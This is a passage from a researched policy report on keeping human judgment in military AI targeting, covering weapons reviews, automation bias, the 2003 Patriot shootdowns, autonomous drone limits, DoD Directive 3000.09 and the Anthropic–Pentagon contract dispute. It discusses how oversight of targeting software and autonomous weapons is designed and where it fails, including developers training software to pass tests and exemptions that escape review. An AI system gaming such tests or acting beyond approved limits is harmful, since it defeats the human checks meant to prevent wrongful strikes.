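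The United States is not bound by the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its reviews cover only "weapons or weapon systems", not other means of warfare. DiNapoli describes three programs from a 2020 American military exercise. TITAN collected data, Prometheus used the data to find threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the coordinates with weapons. Together they covered most of the work that comes before a strike, but Michael Meier, a senior army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none was a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 did not apply to them.

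The approval step may help to create this gap. Buchan regards Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain between identifying a rocket and shooting it down. In Maven, a person's approval interrupts the chain. That approval, which officials cite to reassure the public, may therefore keep the software out of American weapons reviews.

#### What happens after an update

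A software company can change its product every week, while a missile may stay the same for years. Buchan argues that an existing system needs a new legal review only after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia, by contrast, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

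Buchan's test is hard to apply to targeting software, because a change that looks minor can have a large effect. In the worked example, the looser settings tripled the number of wrong nominations without any change to the code. Reviewers could approve a range of error rates instead of a particular version. Engineers would repeat the same tests after every update or change of settings, and a result outside the range would trigger a new review. The developers must not see the test images, or they could train the software to pass.

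### Meaningful human control as a design standard

Weapons review compares a system with existing law. Meaningful human control is a broader standard, and its best-known advocate is Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision. The group developed the idea in briefing papers on autonomous weapons in 2013 and 2014, and has since turned to decision support. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place.

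Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", but it was too vague for engineers to design from. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn it into design requirements. They began with a theory of free will by philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold, roughly, that people control their actions when those actions come from their own ability to recognise and respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to actions carried out through machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

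The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. For example, a commander cares whether children are near a target. If a playground appears beside a building and the software still recommends the same bomb at the same hour, it is not tracking the commander's reasons. Engineers can test for this by adding playgrounds to images of military buildings and checking whether the recommendations change.

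Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do, and it must be fair to hold them responsible. A major who chose the software's settings and knew their error rates might qualify, but an officer who pushes a button whenever a light comes on does not.

These conditions allow for control by people far from the final decision, but they help less when people's reasons conflict. If the designer built in caution and the commander wants speed, the theory does not settle whose reasons the system should track.

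Amoroso and colleagues extend the standard to decision-support systems. They argue that people must be able to judge whether the software's picture of the situation is accurate, form considered views of its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. To make this possible, they recommend slowing the process down for high-stakes decisions, assigning responsibilities clearly along the chain of command, and training officers in "reflective skepticism" as well as in how to operate the software. They do not test these measures.

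The ICRC similarly recommends that users be able to understand and challenge an output, compare it with another source, and have enough time to think. It also identifies a problem with combining many steps in one program. When separate people identify a target, locate it and estimate the harm, each can object to one step. If the officer receives a single finished plan, she can only decide whether to trust all of it. Designers could reduce this problem by letting her reject the harm estimate, for example, without rejecting the identification.

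DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control for all targeting software. An earlier definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly stopping an attack. Another, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, required informed decisions, proper testing and trained operators, but not the ability to intervene. DiNapoli also leaves out that ability, because some defensive systems act too fast for a person to intervene. Under his definition, control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes.

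People can do this when they design and test a system, operate it, or supervise it. DiNapoli argues that less involvement at one stage requires more at another, just as a father lets his own well-taught child walk ahead but keeps hold of a neighbour's child near the road. The comparison works for faults that testing can reveal, but testing cannot reveal that someone will turn a barracks into a school three years later. Even excellent design therefore cannot replace checking the target before the strike.

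### Features that might help people catch mistakes

An officer can question a label only if she can open the image or report behind it, but that access may not be enough. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment that Trabucco and Larsen cite as evidence of automation bias, people often followed a computer's faulty advice even though their reliable instruments contradicted it. Explanations can make the problem worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that they made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

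Amoroso and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people build the best story they can from what they see and ignore what is missing. A good screen would therefore also list gaps in the information, such as "no image since 2019" or "no second source".

Better evidence supports asking the officer to record her own judgment before she sees the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. They relied less on wrong advice when the program made them answer first, wait, or ask for the advice than when it only explained its suggestions. They also disliked the most effective designs the most. The West Point experiment does not show whether answering first helps, because no group saw the advice first. Officers might also stick to a wrong first answer when the software is right.

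Planted test cases would measure an officer's attention and help to maintain it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. An officer checking software that is nearly always right has the same problem, because its errors are rare. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and find out who misses things.

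A headquarters would not need to plant many false target nominations to spot a weak reviewer. Suppose it plants 20 and requires the reviewer to catch at least 16. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of false nominations would pass only about one time in 20, and one who catches 90 per cent would fail only about one time in 20. Because someone could attack a planted target, the software must block any order to fire on it and keep it off other headquarters' maps, and it would be safer to start the tests in exercises.

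Limits on approvals have a precedent in medicine. American rules allow a laboratory technician to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours. The rules followed a 1988 law on laboratory standards, which Congress passed after newspapers reported that some laboratories paid technicians by the slide and missed cancers. They also require a second person to re-examine at least a tenth of the cases that the first judged normal. A similar check would be an inefficient way to find launchers that software had missed. In the worked example, people would have to check about 981 of the vehicles that the software passed over, and on average only one would be a launcher.

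These features will do little if superiors reward the wrong behaviour. An anonymous Israeli source told *+972 Magazine* that the army judged staff by how many targets they generated, much as those laboratories had paid by the slide. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer will take the blame if she wrongly overrides the software, but can blame the AI if she accepts its bad advice. A headquarters could instead judge its reviewers by how many planted mistakes they catch.

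### The cost in time

Officers object that every safeguard slows them down. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was responsible for defending North America, told senators that people had to supervise some systems rather than approve each step, so that forces could make decisions "at the speed of relevance". DiNapoli replies that the argument from military advantage could justify dropping any restraint in war, since proportionality and the ban on chemical weapons also limit what armed forces can do.

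His reply is right in principle, but some measures take much more time than others. Dated entries, records and tests of error rates add almost nothing to the time an officer spends on a decision. Recording her own judgment first might add 20 seconds per decision, which would total 63 minutes of a ten-hour shift for the 189 nominations in the worked example.

A limit of ten reviews an hour would have a bigger drawback. After ten hours the reviewer would have reviewed 100 nominations, and about 42 launchers would be among the 89 still waiting. Any of those launchers could fire in the meantime. A second reviewer would clear nearly all of that backlog, so the main drawback is the need for more staff rather than the delay. If an army has saved as many targeting staff as Maven's supporters claim, it could assign a few more people to review.

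Faster software does not always give people more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues consider AI that detects nuclear missile launches. A missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes, so faster detection should give leaders longer to think. But even very accurate software can raise a false alarm, and the consequences of believing one would be so terrible that people would have to check every warning, which could use up all the time saved.

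The officers' objection is strongest when a missile is seconds from a ship and a limit on approvals could get the crew killed. In such cases, people have to make their checks before they switch the system on.

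## Weapons that fire without approval of each shot

Some weapons already fire without a person approving each shot, and a few of them have been in service for more than forty years. Officials who promise that a person will always make the final decision rarely mention these weapons.

### Why air defences have automatic modes

A mortar bomb fired at a base is in the air for perhaps 30 seconds. Radar needs part of that time to detect the bomb and calculate where it will land, and a gun can reach it only near the end of its fall. An officer would not have time to get confirmation from a second source. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets, shells and mortar bombs, can therefore open fire by itself. The army derived it from Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships use against incoming missiles. Breaking Defense reported that General Murray cited C-RAM as an example of how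 "in many ways we do this already" when he argued for letting machines fire at unmanned targets that meet pre-set criteria.

Predictability, as well as speed, makes this arrangement acceptable. Very few harmless objects fly like a mortar bomb, so the officer who switches the system on can predict fairly well what it will shoot at. Predicting what Patriot will shoot at is harder because it covers a much larger area of sky, where friendly aircraft also fly, and its computer can mistake some of them for missiles.

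### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. A British board of inquiry later found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

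The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery had no codes loaded for another type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

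Breaking Defense attributes all three deaths in 2003 to batteries in automatic mode, but according to the inquiry, the battery's crew themselves launched the missile that hit the Tornado. Human approval did not prevent the shootdown because the crew had little information besides the computer's label and an unanswered query.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

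On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, the track was false, and interference between Patriot radars may have caused it. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. When the headquarters learned of the supposed missile, it ordered the battery to make the launchers ready. The officer who gave the order meant only to prepare them, but because the computer was in automatic mode, making them ready allowed the system to fire, and it immediately launched two interceptors.

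The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the batteries' poor view of the wider airspace. It also found that the system's heavily automated operation suited a mass missile attack, which Iraq never launched. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 batteries. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate was likely to lead to deaths.

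The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The army improved the software that tells aircraft from missiles, and worked on communications and identification. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, argued in 2017 that training had improved much less. Crews still spent more time practising drills than learning how the system could be wrong, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had needed to know.

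### Drones that lose contact with their operators

Air defences fire automatically because there is too little time for a person to approve each shot. The problem for attack drones is that the enemy can cut them off from the person in charge.

In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of these drones need a continuous link to an operator, who steers by watching the drone's camera feed. A jammer can drown out the signal, and a hill can block it as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before the drone reaches its target.

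One remedy is for the operator to lock on to a truck while she still has a clear picture and let software follow it for the last few seconds. She has chosen the truck, so the drone is still semi-autonomous. But if the truck passes behind a bus, the software may start following the bus, and she will not see the mistake.

A drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target must abort its mission or find a target by itself, as Russia's V2U reportedly can. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone and that Russia has come closest, but later says Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The first statement is safer to rely on because it at least distinguishes the V2U from a drone that can carry out every part of a mission alone.

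An army facing jamming has alternatives to weapons that fire without approval of each shot. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot interrupt, though the cable limits their range and can snag or break. An army can also program a drone to abandon its attack when the link to its operator fails. A small drone may cost only a few hundred dollars, so an army can often accept losing one to avoid hitting a bus. The loss is much more serious if the drone was about to stop a tank from overrunning a trench.

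### Too many drones for one person

Murray's imagined attack by a hundred drones shows how quickly it becomes impossible for people to approve each shot. If radar detects the drones five kilometres away and they fly at 150 kilometres an hour, they arrive in two minutes. One officer would have 1.2 seconds for each drone. Ten officers would have 12 seconds for each, if someone could divide the drones among them without delay.

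Attacking with a swarm is just as difficult. A typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, so a hundred separate strikes would take 300 to 600. If one officer instead launched a hundred drones at once and spent 30 seconds approving a target for each, she would need 50 minutes. If the batteries lasted 25 minutes, half the drones would run out of power before she got to them.

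She could approve several targets at once, such as a column of 12 armoured vehicles on her screen. This preserves much of her judgment as long as the column stays together. If the enemy vehicles are scattered and hidden, she can only describe what the drones should look for and where, so she is permitting attacks on vehicles that nobody has seen yet.

### Deciding in advance

Suppose this officer wants to destroy rocket launchers that hide in a valley and come out at night. She sends a group of drones with these limits:

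- **Target:** truck-mounted rocket launchers only.
- **Area:** the valley, which is eight kilometres long and five wide.
- **Time:** 2.00 to 2.40 am.
- **Number:** no more than four attacks.
- **Stopping:** a drone breaks off if it detects anyone on foot within 50 metres of the target, leaves the valley or receives a recall order.

These limits are her decision about the use of force, and she has good reasons for them. Surveillance over several nights has shown about one civilian vehicle an hour in the valley. In tests under similar conditions, the software mistook one civilian vehicle in 100 for a launcher. The chance of such a mistake during the 40 minutes is therefore less than 1 per cent.

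At 2.15 another unit bombs a bridge on the main road, and drivers divert through the valley at 300 vehicles an hour. By 2.40, 125 vehicles have passed under the drones, and the chance that the software has mistaken at least one for a launcher has risen to about 72 per cent. The people at risk are in vehicles, not on foot. The drones are still searching the approved area, at the approved time, for the approved type of target, and nobody has broken an order.

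The officer can recall the drones if she hears about the bridge and the enemy is not jamming her signal. She could have guarded against jamming by making the drones stop unless they received a new signal every five minutes, but the enemy could then end the attack by jamming the signal. A shorter authorisation would also help. If it lasted ten minutes, at most 50 diverted vehicles would pass, and the chance of a mistake would be about 40 per cent, which is still far too high.

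The best additional limit would have been for the drone to stop if more than a few vehicles appeared within ten minutes. This limit is obvious once someone has thought of the bridge. It would not help if a ceasefire began at 2.20, because a drone's camera cannot detect one.

An officer can exercise real authority in advance if she knows the place and the software, and if little is likely to change while the weapon is active. These conditions usually hold for a gun that defends a base by firing at incoming mortar bombs. For a drone searching a valley with a road through it, they may hold for ten minutes but not for an hour.

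### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a researcher at Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre, proposes a formal way to make such decisions. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she suggests that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before using an autonomous system that they will not be able to supervise closely. She bases the idea on the advance care directives that patients can sign to state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

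She describes how people would prepare to sign one. For a very fast system, such as an automatic response to a cyber attack, a simulator would slow events down so that they could study each decision. For a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle that spends weeks at sea, the simulator would speed events up. They would watch a swarm face many dangers and use the results to write rules for it. Commanders would also work with the systems in exercises and trials to learn from experience whether they could identify lawful targets.

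This has a clear advantage over a rushed approval while a missile is arriving, because people can spend a week consulting experts and arguing about a difficult case. Devitt also points to an uncrewed Australian vessel, the Bluebottle, that hands over to a remote operator when it needs help avoiding a collision. A directive could similarly specify when a machine must call a person back in.

The medical comparison has two weaknesses. A patient makes choices about her own body, while a commander makes them about strangers who have not consented. A patient also usually has a doctor at the bedside who can notice if her situation differs from the one she had in mind, but nobody does this for the drones in the valley.

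Devitt acknowledges that her chapter does not set specific legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits, or evaluate the risks of any particular use, which are the hardest parts to write. Another difficulty is that she holds people morally responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen. A directive would therefore make the officer responsible for the risks she studied or should have studied, but perhaps not for the traffic from the bridge. It would still be a useful record of what the officer had considered, unless headquarters began reusing old directives with only the date changed.

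### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy already relies on decisions made in advance. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to complete their attacks within time, geographic and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request further input from an operator.

Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called the term flexible and said the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this account, human judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not include approving each target.

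The directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons, so it could hardly require a person in the loop. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The text contains no such statement. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, had tried to correct this misconception a year earlier.

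Whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class or a particular model of tank does not qualify. The officer who sent drones to look for launchers in the valley was therefore using an autonomous weapon, however carefully she set its limits.

#### Senior review and its exemptions

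Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and has passed a legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or place of use requires a new approval.

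The exemptions cover most of the automatic weapons that forces have used for years:

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a missile attack | Autonomous; exempt from senior review |
| Supervised weapon that defends a drone against enemy equipment | Autonomous; exempt from senior review |
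| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Autonomous; exempt if it meets the rules for non-lethal weapons |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Autonomous; needs senior review twice |
| Landmine | Outside the directive |
| Software that only proposes targets | Outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon system |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only those intended to attack "materiel", meaning equipment, and only if an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Because the exemptions depend on the intended target, a battery intended to stop missiles can qualify even if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile and kills the pilot.

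The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires notice of such waivers under a law entitled *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. Outsiders know little about how often the review happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report by Congress's research service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. The lack of known reviews may mean that the rules discouraged developers, that the exemptions covered nearly everything they built, or that the reviews were secret.

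The 2023 revision was meant to make the process easier to follow. It added a flow chart and a working group to advise officials, and expanded the document from 15 to 24 pages without imposing major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Horowitz told reporters at the time that it did not prohibit "any particular weapon system".

#### Testing

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, must go through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers also have to look for unexpected behaviour and test the software again after changes to check that its safety features still work. These rules address some of what went wrong with Patriot, whose classification criteria did not suit the conditions its crews met in Iraq.

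The directive does not specify an acceptable error rate. It calls for developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking. Test quality also depends on the people available to run the tests. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

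### The overdue revision and the dispute over software

The White House order of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

The order requires AI systems to be controllable but does not mention a person in the loop. It defines controllable as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". An officer could meet that standard by watching a weapon and stopping it, or by correcting its settings after it attacked the wrong vehicle.

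A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons operate within a defined area and that people can stop them. Horowitz was less concerned, because he expected the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. Their incentive to do so is strong when a faulty weapon endangers its own crew, as a missile that explodes on launch would, but weaker when the people at risk are drivers far away.

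The revision could also settle whether targeting software belongs under the directive. The directive currently covers software that identifies and ranks targets if it is part of a weapon system, such as a tank's fire controls, but not if it does the same work in a headquarters, as Maven does.

CSIS wants to close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons. This is consistent with the directive, whose definition already depends on what the person does and not on what the machine is made of. But the proposed definition would exclude Maven as long as a person approves each strike. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include Maven and perhaps the software that schedules fuel deliveries.

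It might be better to treat targeting software as semi-autonomous if a person approves targets before the software sends them to weapons. The software would then need realistic testing and understandable displays, but three senior officials would not have to approve every new version. Just Security also prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them, and warns that people in the debate disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

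### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive awaits revision, the Pentagon is creating an organisation to buy and field many more of the weapons the directive governs. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own command to support it.

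The command does not exist yet. A 30 November memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching an initial capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

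The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Unmanned drones need not be autonomous, since a person can pilot one remotely and choose every target. But a force that needs three to six people for each drone cannot expand cheaply, so the command will be under pressure to adopt software that lets one person direct many drones.

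The Pentagon's budget suggests how large the expansion could be. Its existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the group's 2027 budget request was about $54 billion, CSIS reports. Directive 3000.09 makes combatant commanders responsible for using such weapons only in ways that testers and reviewers have approved. If the new command also supplies standard software and default limits for thousands of drones, the staff who choose those defaults will influence more attacks than any officer who launches a single swarm.

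## Attempts to make human authority a binding rule

The staff who choose those defaults will work under rules that the Pentagon writes and can change. Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision is even easier to drop, because his successor could do so without announcing it. For a rule to be firmer, someone outside the armed forces must share control over it. In 2026 an AI company relied on a contract for this, an advocacy group asked Congress for a statute, and most of the governments at a conference in Geneva asked for a treaty.

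### Who can change a rule and who can enforce it

| Form | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Cooper's statement of March 2026 | The speaker or a successor | Superiors, voters and the press |
| Internal policy | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leaders | The chain of command |
| Contract term | A supplier's ban on certain uses | Both parties together; either can refuse to renew | The other party, by ending supply or suing |
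| Statute | A law requiring human approval | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Congress, through money and oversight; sometimes courts |
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I | The states that joined; each can usually withdraw | Other states; sometimes courts |

If the Pentagon wanted drones to attack trucks on a road without a person approving each target, the obstacle would depend on the kind of rule in place. If there were only a promise, an official would face awkward questions. The defence secretary could replace a directive by signing a new one. Under a contract term, the Pentagon would have to persuade its supplier to change the term or find another supplier. Under a statute, it would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Under a treaty, the United States would have to withdraw in view of its allies, usually after a waiting period.

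States sometimes withdraw from treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the one that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty does make abandoning a rule slower and more public, and its supporters often can't hope for more than that.

Enforcement also depends on outsiders finding out what happened. A court cannot apply a rule about human approval if the armed forces keep the approval records secret. Eight months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

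### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted those terms for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

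That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave mainly technical reasons for the company's limits on the use of Claude. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, he argued that existing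 law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, which software could combine into a detailed account of her life. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict the purpose for which its founders created the company.

The Pentagon objected mainly to letting a supplier decide how it could use AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Michael complained that the terms restricted the armed forces more than the law did. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

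An officer with a hundred drones two minutes away has no time to call a software company. There is also a democratic argument for Hegseth's position, because voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but not a chief executive. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks is unsafe, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. That refusal would be harder to defend if no other supplier had a comparable model.

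Anthropic had less power than the word "veto" suggests. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed Claude, the company could not see users' requests, change the model or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might have learned of it from the news. It could then have gone to court or refused to supply the next model. This lack of control makes the Pentagon's fear of interference during a battle less convincing, but it also made the limit a weak safeguard.

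### The blacklisting and the court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to rely on and the second that the military can't do without it.

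Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The bombing of Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most of the claims on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might supply a corrupted update.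 Lin found no evidence for that either. The day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. But she noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling gave Anthropic no right to impose its limits. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

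The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during a war, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

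On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven.

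The courts have considered how the government may treat a supplier that asks for human approval of lethal strikes, but none of these rulings decides whether that approval is required. The Pentagon can avoid a supplier's limit by buying from someone else.

### What the contracts left out

Anthropic's limit would not have changed how American forces chose their targets in Iran. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had been used in the Minab strike, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not apply when software ranks targets and a person approves each one, even if that person knows little about them.

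OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the agreement permits all lawful purposes but bars using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so this clause prohibits much less than it first appears to. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not weaken the clause simply by rewriting the directive.

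OpenAI also kept its models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, and said that its own cleared staff would stay involved. The cloud restriction is a practical barrier as well as a legal one, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His criticism is too sweeping if it includes the cloud restriction. But the restriction does not stop a headquarters with a good connection from using a cloud model to propose hundreds of targets a day.

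Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work without seeking similar limits. A company that insists on stricter terms risks losing contracts to a competitor that does not. Some OpenAI and Google employees saw this risk and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting the company.

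A contract that allows "all lawful uses" of AI limits its use only as far as the law does. American law does not clearly require a person to approve each attack, so supporters of a firmer rule have turned to Congress.

### The case for a legal minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made this necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

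The group bases its argument more on military effectiveness than on morality, because AI can fail in unfamiliar conditions. ARI reports that Maven's image-recognition software had been trained mainly on scenes from the Middle East and did poorly when American forces first used it to watch refugees moving through Ukraine. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. A person might notice such a mismatch, but only if the system allows enough time to check.

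Five seconds is very little time. ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Part of its evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver who looks up at the road can see most of what matters, but an officer reading a label cannot, even with five more seconds.

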